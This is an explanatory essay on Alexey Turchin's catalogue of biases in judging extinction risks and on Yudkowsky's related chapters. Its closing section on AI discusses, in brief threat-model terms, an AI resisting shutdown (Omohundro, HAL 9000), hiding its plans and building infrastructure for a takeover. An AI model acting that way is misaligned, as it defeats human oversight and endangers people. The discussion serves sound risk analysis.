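# Alexey Turchin's catalogue of biases in judging global catastrophic risks

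## The book, its author and the chapter it extends

*Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (in Russian, *Структура глобальной катастрофы*) is a 2008 book about the ways humanity could die out in the twenty-first century. Its author, the Moscow writer Alexey Turchin, included a catalogue of more than a hundred errors, some specific to artificial intelligence, that people make when they judge such dangers. The catalogue extends Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter published the same year in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, covered ten errors. Turchin translated the chapter into Russian.

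A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would severely harm people across the world, such as a nuclear war or a very bad pandemic. Extinction risk is the extreme case, a possible event that would leave no human survivors. Yudkowsky often writes of "existential risk", which is broader than extinction risk. According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the term covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including some that people could survive.

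The other two terms come from psychology. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but fails in predictable ways. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that pushes many people's answers in the same direction. Yudkowsky illustrates both with a study from the 1970s, in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose the first, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but R is more common as the third letter. Random mistakes would have roughly cancelled out across the group, but nearly all of these were in the same direction.

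### Turchin and the history of the book

According to *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him as an advisory board member, Turchin studied physics and art history at Moscow State University and was active in the Russian Transhumanist Movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, credits him with all the Russian translations on its site. They include Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, a primer on the doomsday argument (which tries to infer how long humanity will last from our place in the sequence of human births) and two texts by Yudkowsky, one on artificial intelligence and one on biases. Turchin also wrote about stranger dangers, including the possibility that a radio signal from an alien civilisation might carry a hostile program.

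Turchin therefore knew the English literature closely and early. Yudkowsky's draft of 31 August 2006 predates the Oxford volume by two years, so a translator could work from it before the chapter was printed.

The Russian text of *Structure of the Global Catastrophe* came out in 2008 as an online book, the second volume in the series "Dialogues about the Future", edited by I. V. Sledzevsky and V. Prajd. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a foreword. The institute's publications page lists the foreword as *Parenthetical Word in Alexei Turchins Structure of the Global Catastrophe* (2008), where "Parenthetical Word" is probably a literal translation of *вводное слово*, "introductory word". The Moscow publisher URSS later issued a print edition. Vnutskih (2017), in *Global Catastrophic Risks in the Light of Unified Objectively Determined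 Universal Process*, cites it as a 431-page book from 2011, while other authors give 2010.

The same Oxford page lists Turchin's *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008) from Lulu, a self-publishing company. The date may well be that of the Russian original, not the Lulu edition. Turchin later wrote that his attempts to translate the book into English "didn't work well" and that he was slowly turning its content into articles.

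Readers can easily confuse the book with another that Turchin published the same year, *Война и еще 25 сценариев конца света* ("War and 25 more scenarios of the end of the world"), a 320-page paperback from the publisher Evropa. He returned to the subject in *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), written with Batin, which presents the century as a choice between physical immortality and global catastrophe, and then in English journal articles. One of these, *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), objects that the many ideas for preventing catastrophe lack any order and sorts them into a two-dimensional map, an approach that reflects the same habit of mind as the catalogue.

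### Why a book about dangers also lists errors

Nobody can check their intuitions about human extinction against past counts, as an insurer can when estimating next year's road deaths. Turchin made this point in *A map typology of human extinction risks*, a later post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that because extinction is unique and by definition leaves no observers, a probability can only show how much weight someone gives one scenario relative to another. He called the figures on his own map "more or less arbitrary" and included them to show that the risks are high and growing, with a total of around 50 per cent.

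A figure of that sort rests almost entirely on the judgement of the person who offers it, so anything that biases that judgement also biases the figure. This is less true of asteroid impacts, because astronomers can work out their rate from physical evidence. There is no such record for a technology that does not exist yet, so estimates of its dangers depend mostly on intuition.

Vnutskih, a philosopher in Perm who is critical of the field's foundations, sees this reasoning as close to the field's centre. He says its researchers believe that cognitive biases hinder sound assessment. He adds observation selection, the distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record. He also cites Bostrom's argument that decisions have to rest on subjective risk. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This is now known to be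 physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on the best estimate they have. If he is right, how well people estimate risk matters as much as the facts about the bomb.

Yudkowsky gives a more practical reason for treating errors as a subject of their own. Asteroids and engineered viruses have almost nothing in common, and each needs its own specialists, but those specialists make the same kinds of mistakes. He cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. He also cites Lord Kelvin, who calculated carefully, by several independent methods, that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. Competent physicists made both errors. Yudkowsky therefore wants every committee on such risks to include someone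 who knows both the physics and the record of confident mistakes.

### The ten biases in Yudkowsky's chapter

Nine of the ten come from, or lean on, the experimental study of judgement that Tversky and Kahneman began. The last comes from social psychology. In the order of the chapter they are:

- Availability: people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers a human extinction.
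- Hindsight bias: people who know how an event turned out overrate how predictable it was.
- Black swans, Nassim Taleb's name for very rare events with very large effects: people who think the past was predictable leave such events out of the future.
- The conjunction fallacy: a more detailed story can seem more probable, although no added detail can make it so.
- Confirmation bias: people look for evidence that fits what they believe, and examine unwelcome evidence harder.
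- Anchoring: a number or image that someone has just met drags their estimate towards it, even when it is plainly irrelevant.
- The affect heuristic: a general good or bad feeling about a technology takes the place of separate judgements about its risks and its benefits.
- Scope neglect: concern hardly grows as the number of victims grows.
- Overconfidence: people are wrong far more often than their stated certainty allows.
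- Bystander apathy: each member of a group waits to see how the others react, so the group may do less than one person alone would.

The conjunction fallacy bears most directly on forecasts. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

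A second experiment rules out the explanation that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked one of three sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, and would win $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. The second sequence is the first with a green in front, so any rolls that win for the second also win for the first. From a given starting roll, the first has a chance of 2 in 243 (about 0.8 per cent) and the second a chance of 4 in 729 (about 0.5 per cent). Even so, 65 per cent of the students bet on the second, which has the largest share of greens and so looks most like what a mostly green die would produce.

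Professionals make the same mistake. At a congress on forecasting, one group of analysts rated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A separate group rated the chance of both such a break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

This error can raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. A vivid story about a particular war makes that war seem too likely, and a detailed account of why a technology is safe makes safety seem too likely, since the account fails if any one of its steps fails. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of many separate events will happen. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10 per cent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. Yudkowsky puts human extinction in this class because any one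 of several unrelated causes would be enough. The total risk still depends on the individual probabilities, which have to be estimated separately. Seven dangers of 0.1 per cent each give a total of only about 0.7 per cent.

Scope neglect is a different kind of failure. William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets over the ponds. Three groups heard that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds a year respectively. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the offer by a tenth. Kahneman's explanation is that people respond to a mental picture, perhaps of a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, which is the same in all three versions. In earlier work with Jack Knetsch, he had suggested that people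 pay for the satisfaction of having helped, and would pay the same however many birds there were. The economist Glenn Harrison proposed that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" whatever the question.

The effect also appears when human lives are at stake. When Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount people said they would pay rose by a factor of four. But these answers measure how much people care about a risk, not how probable they think it is. Someone could estimate the risk of extinction accurately and still show scope neglect or bystander apathy when deciding what to do about it. Yudkowsky's chapter includes both biases that affect estimates and biases that affect what people do with them.

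Overconfidence is clearly a bias in estimation. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true answers to general knowledge questions. If these people had been well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right, about 20 of 1,000 answers would have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a further experiment, the researchers explained the problem at length and gave feedback on a first round of questions. The share of answers outside the ranges fell from 34 per cent to 19, still far above the expected 2 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance without accident statistics or a precisely confirmed model to calculate from, the statement's true reliability is probably nearer 20 to 1, though he adds that the conversion is not exact.

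He also assured his readers that researchers had tried the obvious ways of making these results go away and had failed. That was a fair claim in 2008, but many experiments on cognitive biases had failed to reproduce by 2018, according to a later LessWrong post, *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*. The post also identifies some that reproduced well and are relevant to the risks of artificial intelligence. Appearing in the same chapter is therefore not enough reason to trust all ten biases equally.

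Yudkowsky limited his list to mistakes supported by experiments, and he said it covered only a small subset even of those. He had also noticed habits of thought that seemed peculiar to extinction. For example, people who would never hurt a child hear that the species might end and say that perhaps it does not deserve to survive. He offered this as anecdote because nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about existential risk. Turchin's catalogue is more than ten times as long as Yudkowsky's list, so it can hardly avoid relying on anecdotal observations too.

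## The main errors in the catalogue and how they work

Turchin's catalogue starts with errors that people can make only about threats to humanity's existence, then covers biases that distort judgement of any risk, and then general errors of logic. It also has separate entries on particular technologies such as artificial intelligence. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's ten biases belong to the second group, since a person can be overconfident about a house fire as easily as about extinction. Turchin adds most to the first group, which includes observation selection, a topic with no section of its own in Yudkowsky's chapter.

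In *Futurology. XXI Century*, Batin and Turchin later gave a shorter list of 25 errors. At least four of them are missing from Yudkowsky's list of ten: a rule about statements of impossibility, a warning about expected benefit, an objection to discounting the future, and the idea that biases reinforce one another. These are easier to dispute than the experimental findings Yudkowsky collected.

### Observation selection

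In a world where people face a 50 per cent chance of extinction every century, their chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If the chance of extinction is instead 0.1 per cent per century, their chance of surviving is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99 per cent. Historians looking back over those ten centuries would find no extinction in either world, because they could not exist if one had occurred.

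Turchin concludes that our past survival does not show that we will be safe in the future. Vnutskih quotes the best-known academic version of this idea, a 2010 paper in which Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named it the "anthropic shadow". Catastrophes above a certain severity destroy all observers and the conditions for new ones to appear, so nobody can find them in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that anyone who infers the odds of disaster from past disasters has to correct for these missing catastrophes.

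Survival is still evidence that a world is safe. Suppose there are a million worlds of each kind at the start. After ten centuries, about 977 of the dangerous ones and 990,000 of the safe ones remain. If every surviving historian bet on living in a safe world, 99.9 per cent of them would win. So someone who began with even odds between the two kinds should end with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the safe kind. The philosopher John Leslie makes the same point with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

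The starting odds also matter. Someone who had reason to think the dangerous world a million times more likely than the alternative would still think it about a thousand times more likely after ten centuries without a catastrophe.

The dispute is harder to settle for catastrophes that happened before people existed. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković, an astronomer, uses a toy model in which P is the probability of a catastrophe and Q is the probability that observers appear despite it. If observers always appear where no catastrophe happens, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). Ćirković divides P by this share to get an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", which equals (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

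For example, if P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, the catastrophe hits 500 of 1,000 planets. Observers appear on 50 of those and on all 500 that escaped. Only 9 per cent of the 550 inhabited planets have the catastrophe in their past, although the true rate is 50 per cent. The parameter is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

Ćirković's main example does not quite fit the assumption that quiet planets always produce observers. The Chicxulub impact, about 65 million years ago, helped to clear the way for mammals. A much weaker impact might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a much stronger one might have killed the mammals as well, so only a narrow range of impacts would have led to humans, which is the "Goldilocks problem" of the title. Here observation selection favours disasters of a particular size over both larger ones and none at all.

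In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record in the way survivorship usually does. If we add to the 1,000 planets above another 1,000 on which the catastrophe has a probability of only 1 per cent, observers with a clean record live on 500 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones. The odds are therefore about 2 to 1 that such an observer's planet is safe. Ignoring observation selection and simply comparing the probabilities of escaping, 50 per cent and 99 per cent, gives the same answer.

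The correction appears only if observers take their own existence for granted and look at proportions among inhabited planets. Of these planets, 500 of the 550 dangerous ones and 990 of the 991 safe ones have a clean record. Those shares are so close that a clean record barely helps observers tell the two kinds apart.

If one's own existence counts as evidence, the shadow largely disappears. But counting it as evidence also favours any theory on which more observers exist, sometimes against strong physical evidence, and many philosophers find that hard to accept. The catalogue is therefore right to warn against naively estimating risk from the number of centuries without a catastrophe, but the claim that the true danger must be higher than the record suggests is much less secure.

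Evidence other than survival can avoid this difficulty. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, deals with events that could destroy the Earth or much more, such as a change in the state of empty space that spreads at the speed of light. Physicists had worried that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States might set off such an event. Tegmark and Bostrom argue that the Earth's survival for billions of years is not reassuring, because any observer must live somewhere that has survived. They instead use the date the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed fairly late, so they conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once per billion years.

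That limit does not cover dangers that depend on new technology, and it is little help in judging smaller natural disasters. To estimate the risk from such disasters, many researchers still rely on the length of human history. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion. At 0.1 per cent, it would be about 14 per cent. On the ordinary reading, our survival makes the 1 per cent figure very hard to believe but is compatible with 0.1 per cent.

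Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues against using this argument to dismiss natural risks. The record of the distant past contains little information about how modern civilisation would cope. A severe solar storm would hardly have affected people without electricity, but it could now disable power grids on which billions depend. This objection holds even without an anthropic shadow, because a complete record would still describe a different kind of society. Survival through the Stone Age also doesn't rule out global catastrophes short of extinction.

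The same point applies more strongly to new dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If they had carried a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction throughout, humanity would have had a 45 per cent chance of surviving this long. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 92 per cent. Because 80 years is a short period, survival favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1, so Turchin's conclusion holds up well here even for someone who rejects observation selection entirely.

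In a later paper, *A Pin and a Balloon*, written with two anonymous co-authors, Turchin (2022) estimates that in most plausible cases the anthropic shadow shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of between 10 and 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. Turchin's main worry in the paper is "anthropic fragility". If the Earth has stayed habitable partly by luck, a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action might be enough to trigger it, as a pin bursts a stretched balloon. Turchin applies this to the climate and argues that tipping points may lie closer than the record suggests, which would make runaway warming more probable. But this inference depends on the contested step about existence, and on the climate being the sort of system that drifts towards a threshold. Physical evidence about the climate would be a better guide to whether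 it does than the fact that we are here.

### Statements of impossibility

Batin and Turchin claim that statements of impossibility prove false more often than statements of possibility. For example, in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Enrico Fermi had a working reactor nine years later. Lord Kelvin's limit on the age of the Earth was another statement of impossibility that proved false.

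The claim cannot be right as a general rule, though, because each kind of statement is the denial of the other. If 30 of 100 proposed inventions can be built, someone who calls them all impossible is wrong 30 times, and someone who calls them all possible is wrong 70 times. If 70 can be built, the result reverses. The rule can only be about the statements people actually make, and nobody has an unbiased sample of those.

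People also remember more false claims of impossibility than false claims of possibility. A single working machine disproves the claim that it was impossible, and the story becomes famous, but no number of failed attempts can disprove a claim of possibility, because the next attempt might succeed. False claims of possibility are usually forgotten, except where a law of physics rules them out, as it does for perpetual motion. The fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere was a false claim of possibility.

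As a rule of thumb, a claim that something is impossible deserves far more trust when it follows from the conservation of energy than when it amounts to "I can't see how anyone would do it". Someone assessing a catastrophe should ask which kind of claim they are dealing with. This applies to pessimistic claims too, since "nothing can prevent this" is also a claim of impossibility.

### Expected benefit

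The expected benefit of an action is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. Batin and Turchin illustrate its misuse with a plan to sacrifice 20 people in the hope of saving 2,000. Because 1 per cent of 2,000 is 20, the expected benefit exceeds the 20 lives sacrificed whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent, and the plan then appears justified.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on a number that the planner has probably guessed. A planner who believes in a 5 per cent chance expects to save 100 people. If the real chance is 0.5 per cent, the plan saves 10 on average and kills 20. The deaths are certain even if the guess is wrong, and people keen on a plan are unlikely to guess low. Much of the error here comes from overconfidence, which is on Yudkowsky's list.

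This problem is far worse when the risk is extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, sacrificing 20 people would save 20 lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 400 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, or rule out that the same plan raises the risk by as much. A planner who accepted the calculation could justify almost any sacrifice.

Many people would also refuse to kill the 20 if the chance of success were 50 per cent, because they think it wrong to kill some people to save others, while other people would accept. If both groups understand the probabilities, neither has made an error of judgement of the kind that psychologists study. The entry is a useful warning about unreliable inputs, but it cannot settle the moral question, and calling either answer a bias would hide the disagreement.

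### Discounting the future

Discounting the future means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 17,000 deaths 200 years from now. Batin and Turchin include discounting among their errors, and in this example it does seem arbitrary to care less about people because they are born later.

But economists discount for several reasons, and some of them are sound. Money available now can earn interest, and later generations may be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. Neither reason implies that their lives matter less. A third reason is that there may be no one left to benefit. In the dangerous world described earlier, a benefit due in ten centuries has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching anyone, and in the safe world a 99 per cent chance. Planners would be wrong to give it equal weight in both. In 2006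 the economist Nicholas Stern, reviewing climate change for the British government, rejected discounting for the mere passage of time but kept a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for extinction. That rate corresponds to a risk of nearly 10 per cent per century.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) develops this third reason in an economic model with two sources of impatience, the risk that an individual dies and the risk that everyone does. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, who will enjoy what their parents leave behind, but extinction removes the children too. In every scenario in the paper, a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume before the end comes. The paradox is that people who acknowledge the risk have less incentive to pay for preventing it, since prevention is an investment in a future they now think less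 likely. Publicising extinction risk could therefore weaken the incentive to reduce it. Correcting biases would not remove this impatience, because in the model it is a consistent response to danger.

The remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, which means caring less about a life only because it comes later. Many philosophers reject it and some economists defend it, often because it matches how people behave. Batin and Turchin go further than most of its critics by calling the value of a life infinite and therefore exempt from discounting.

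Giving each life infinite value does protect it from discounting, since an infinite quantity multiplied by any positive discount factor is still infinite. But it also stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability or number of people. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a life would then be worth as much as a certainty, and saving one person would be worth as much as saving a million. The entry on expected benefit would no longer hold either, because the 20 people sacrificed and the 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 would both have infinite value. If birds' lives had infinite value too, someone who held this view could not explain what is wrong with the people who offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

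One can say that lives are extremely important without getting these results. One way is to give every life the same large finite value whenever it occurs, which rules out pure time preference, and the arithmetic still works. Another is to hold that money and lives do not belong on one scale. Batin and Turchin put one contested ethical position in a list of mistakes.

### Biases that reinforce one another

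Batin and Turchin's remaining entry describes how biases can combine, with the result of one becoming the starting point for another. Someone who sees a catastrophe film may anchor on its plot, then look for news that fits it, and end up far more confident than the evidence justifies. Yudkowsky also links some of his ten biases, noting for example that hindsight bias contributes to the neglect of black swans. His closing summary, as Vnutskih quotes it, adds that people may find extinction so unpleasant to think about that they search harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it might.

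Biases acting together could have a large effect on an estimate. If three independent biases each halve it, together they reduce it to an eighth, and ten would reduce it to about a thousandth. But if five of the ten halved it and five doubled it, they would cancel out. Two entries in the catalogue may also describe the same underlying tendency, and counting both would then exaggerate the total effect. Studies of single biases cannot show which of these happens when people think about extinction. Researchers would have to measure the biases together, in the same people and on the same question. Until they do, the claim that biases reinforce one another is a reason for wider uncertainty about an estimate, but not for raising or lowering it.

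To their credit, Batin and Turchin admit that they are attached to a positive scenario, and their book's description says it is meant to move readers to act towards one. This attachment may have affected which futures they considered as well as how likely they thought the good one was. The book presents a choice between immortality and catastrophe, which leaves out many futures in which people live somewhat longer, still die, and get through some very bad disasters.

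## Errors in reasoning about artificial intelligence

Turchin's catalogue treats artificial intelligence separately from other technologies, and Yudkowsky gave AI its own chapter in the Oxford volume. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) explains that many biases grow stronger when information is sparse, as it is for AI, so people need to guard against them most where a question is hardest to analyse. The errors described below come from Yudkowsky's chapter and the wider debate about AI, not from Turchin's catalogue.

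### Thinking one understands AI

Yudkowsky's chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. By 2006 the field had a reputation for making huge promises and breaking them, which most observers took as a sign that AI is hard. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the difficulty did not explain the promises, since building a star from hydrogen is also hard and astronomers have no reputation for promising to build one and failing. His explanation was that people find it unusually easy to believe they know far more about AI than they do.

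A civil engineer cannot say whether an arbitrary structure would hold a 30-ton vehicle, but can design a particular bridge that will, with a margin for error. An alchemist hoped that his recipe would turn lead into gold, but could not explain why it should do that rather than turn gold into lead. Yudkowsky likened some early AI researchers to alchemists because they believed that a layered neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a method of repeatedly adjusting the network to reduce its errors.

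That example is weaker now that much larger networks, trained by the same basic method, underlie the leading AI systems. The early researchers may still have had poor reasons for their belief and been right by luck. But the method's success shows that the lack of a detailed explanation for why something should work is weak evidence that it won't.

Yudkowsky's warning has held up better. He feared that AI would come about through a gradual accumulation of working algorithms, built by people who did not understand the whole system but still believed it would be friendly. Developers today can test how a model behaves and explain some of what happens inside it, but they cannot work out from its billions of learned numbers what it will do in every situation. Yudkowsky adds that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if the builders recognize their ignorance. The same warning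 applies to pessimists who are certain that a poorly understood system will turn on its makers, because they have also concluded too early.

### The argument from past failure

Others concluded from the broken promises that a thinking machine could not be built, because researchers had tried for decades and failed. This is the weaker kind of impossibility claim, which rests on failed attempts rather than on a law of nature.

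One can no longer argue from the early failures of artificial intelligence that machines are incapable of difficult and original reasoning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

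The proof does not show that AI will surpass people at everything, which many who fear extinction expect. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligent AI, though he thinks the attempt can do harm even if it fails. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. His denial concerns two companies, so the way to test it is to examine what their methods can do.

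Past failures also deserve some weight. If forecasters have repeatedly promised human-level AI within 20 years and been wrong, their record is a good reason to distrust the next confident date. Ignoring it would itself be base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often similar things have happened. But it is hard to choose which record to use, because critics have also repeatedly named tasks that AI would not manage soon, and have often been wrong.

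The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* separates real controversies among experts from disputes caused only by misunderstanding. Whether and when human-level AI will arrive is a real controversy, according to the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Someone may therefore have good reasons to think such AI is far off, even though "it failed before, so it is impossible" is a bad argument.

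Turchin expects danger from AI sooner than many people do. His *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021) updates an article published in *Futures* in 2019 under a milder title. The journal's reviewers had advised him to leave out specific dates, which might encourage states to pursue AI. By 2021 he thought states had already committed themselves, so he saw little further harm in giving a date. He claims in the title only that such AI is possible by then, so reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would not prove him wrong.

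### Expecting a human mind

Yudkowsky traces the habit of imagining AI as a person to evolution. If an organ needed ten genes, and half the population carried each one independently, only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complicated machinery only out of parts that nearly everyone already has, which is why people in every known culture share the same basic emotions. This similarity let our ancestors predict a stranger by imagining themselves in the stranger's place, and people still do this with things that are not human.

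Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. But when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group, who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Telling people that an AI is not human is therefore not enough to stop them from picturing it as human.

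This habit may lie behind the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. Yudkowsky illustrates the underlying mistake with old science fiction magazine covers on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman. If someone objected that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that advanced aliens would notice how much nicer human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Similarly, a machine could understand exactly what people value without coming to value it. Existing AI models can already be capable without behaving well, since people who download an open model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities.

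Some philosophers hold that anyone who really grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it, but others disagree. If the first group is right, and if there are moral truths to grasp, a very intelligent machine might be moved as well. Engineers would be reckless to rely on this, but a person who believes it holds a disputed theory and is not necessarily biased.

Comparing language models with people does predict some of their behaviour, including their tendency to repeat popular misconceptions, because they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky rejects reasoning by analogy with people on the grounds that the range of possible minds is enormous, and two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. But that range is a poor guide to the designs that companies actually build. The comparison can still mislead people into expecting a machine to hate its makers or to love them, and both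 expectations are equally anthropomorphic.

### Switching it off

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by cutting its power is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 warning in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that even if this worked, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

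The usual objection is that a capable machine would anticipate being turned off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist this, even if it doesn't fear death or hate anyone, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Wilks mentions the best-known fictional case, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 in *2001*, which kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it.

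The plan also requires someone to notice the danger, be willing to act, reach every copy of the system and do so before it causes serious harm. If each of these four steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the plan would work about 66 per cent of the time. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Shutting a system down also becomes more disruptive as hospitals and power companies come to depend on it.

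In a collection of short posts headed *Igor Kiriluk (1974-2022)*, Turchin notes that present infrastructure is not automated enough to run without humans. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity unless it had already built replacement infrastructure. He thinks all ideas about AI risk eventually come down to a few suggestions for how an AI might do this, such as robots that build more robots, or tiny machines made from DNA samples that it mails to people. In others, the AI keeps some humans alive and enslaves them.

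Turchin also describes some chicken-and-egg problems for a hostile AI. It might need superintelligence to invent advanced nanotechnology, and advanced nanotechnology to build computers powerful enough for superintelligence. To hide its plans, it would first have to think about secrecy while its thoughts were still visible. These problems suggest that there could be a period when people can still detect and stop a dangerous system. People can switch off some systems at some times, and researchers can try to find out which, but "we can always switch it off" is a poor general assurance.

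### Built-in rules

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot must also obey orders and protect itself, as long as this does not conflict with a higher law. Surov (2024), in *Законы робототехники Азимова* ("Asimov's Laws of Robotics"), observes that these laws have exceptional authority in debates about the ethics of AI, although attempts to apply them run into fundamental difficulties. Such difficulties could arise in surgery, where a surgeon harms a patient in order to help. A robot that could not allow any harm through inaction might also stop people from smoking or driving. Asimov based many of his stories on problems with the laws.

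Developers of current models face a more basic difficulty, because they cannot write a law into the program. They train a model on examples and written principles, then test whether it behaves accordingly. They still cannot be sure what it will do in a situation unlike any they have tested.

Rules that operate outside the model are more dependable. For example, a program with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever it has learned. Turchin proposes in a short post that a separate, rule-based program check every answer from a language model. He thinks this could work for calculations, self-driving cars and robotics, but not against elaborate hostile plots. This distinction is more useful than a blanket warning against trusting rules. People can write good rules when they know in advance what a bad outcome looks like, but a clever opponent would look for outcomes they had not foreseen.

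### How much intelligence can do

Yudkowsky also thinks that people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein instead of humanity. Human intelligence produced guns and money, which mice don't have, but people who think only of Einstein's talent for physics may conclude that intelligence is no match for a gun or a fortune. On a scale from an amoeba to a human, the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny. A machine well beyond the human range might be as superior to people in persuasion and strategy as in chess.

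Yudkowsky imagines an artificial intelligence that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that a week would give it about 19,000 years of thought. Once it could work out how proteins fold, it would order custom-made proteins from laboratories and have simple molecular machinery within about a week. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, and nothing like this scenario followed. This shows that an ability can arrive in a narrow program long before any machine could use it in the way he describes, though it does not refute the scenario, since AlphaFold is a specialised tool that cannot make plans. The scenario also has many steps, and by Yudkowsky's own account of the conjunction fallacy each one makes it less probable.

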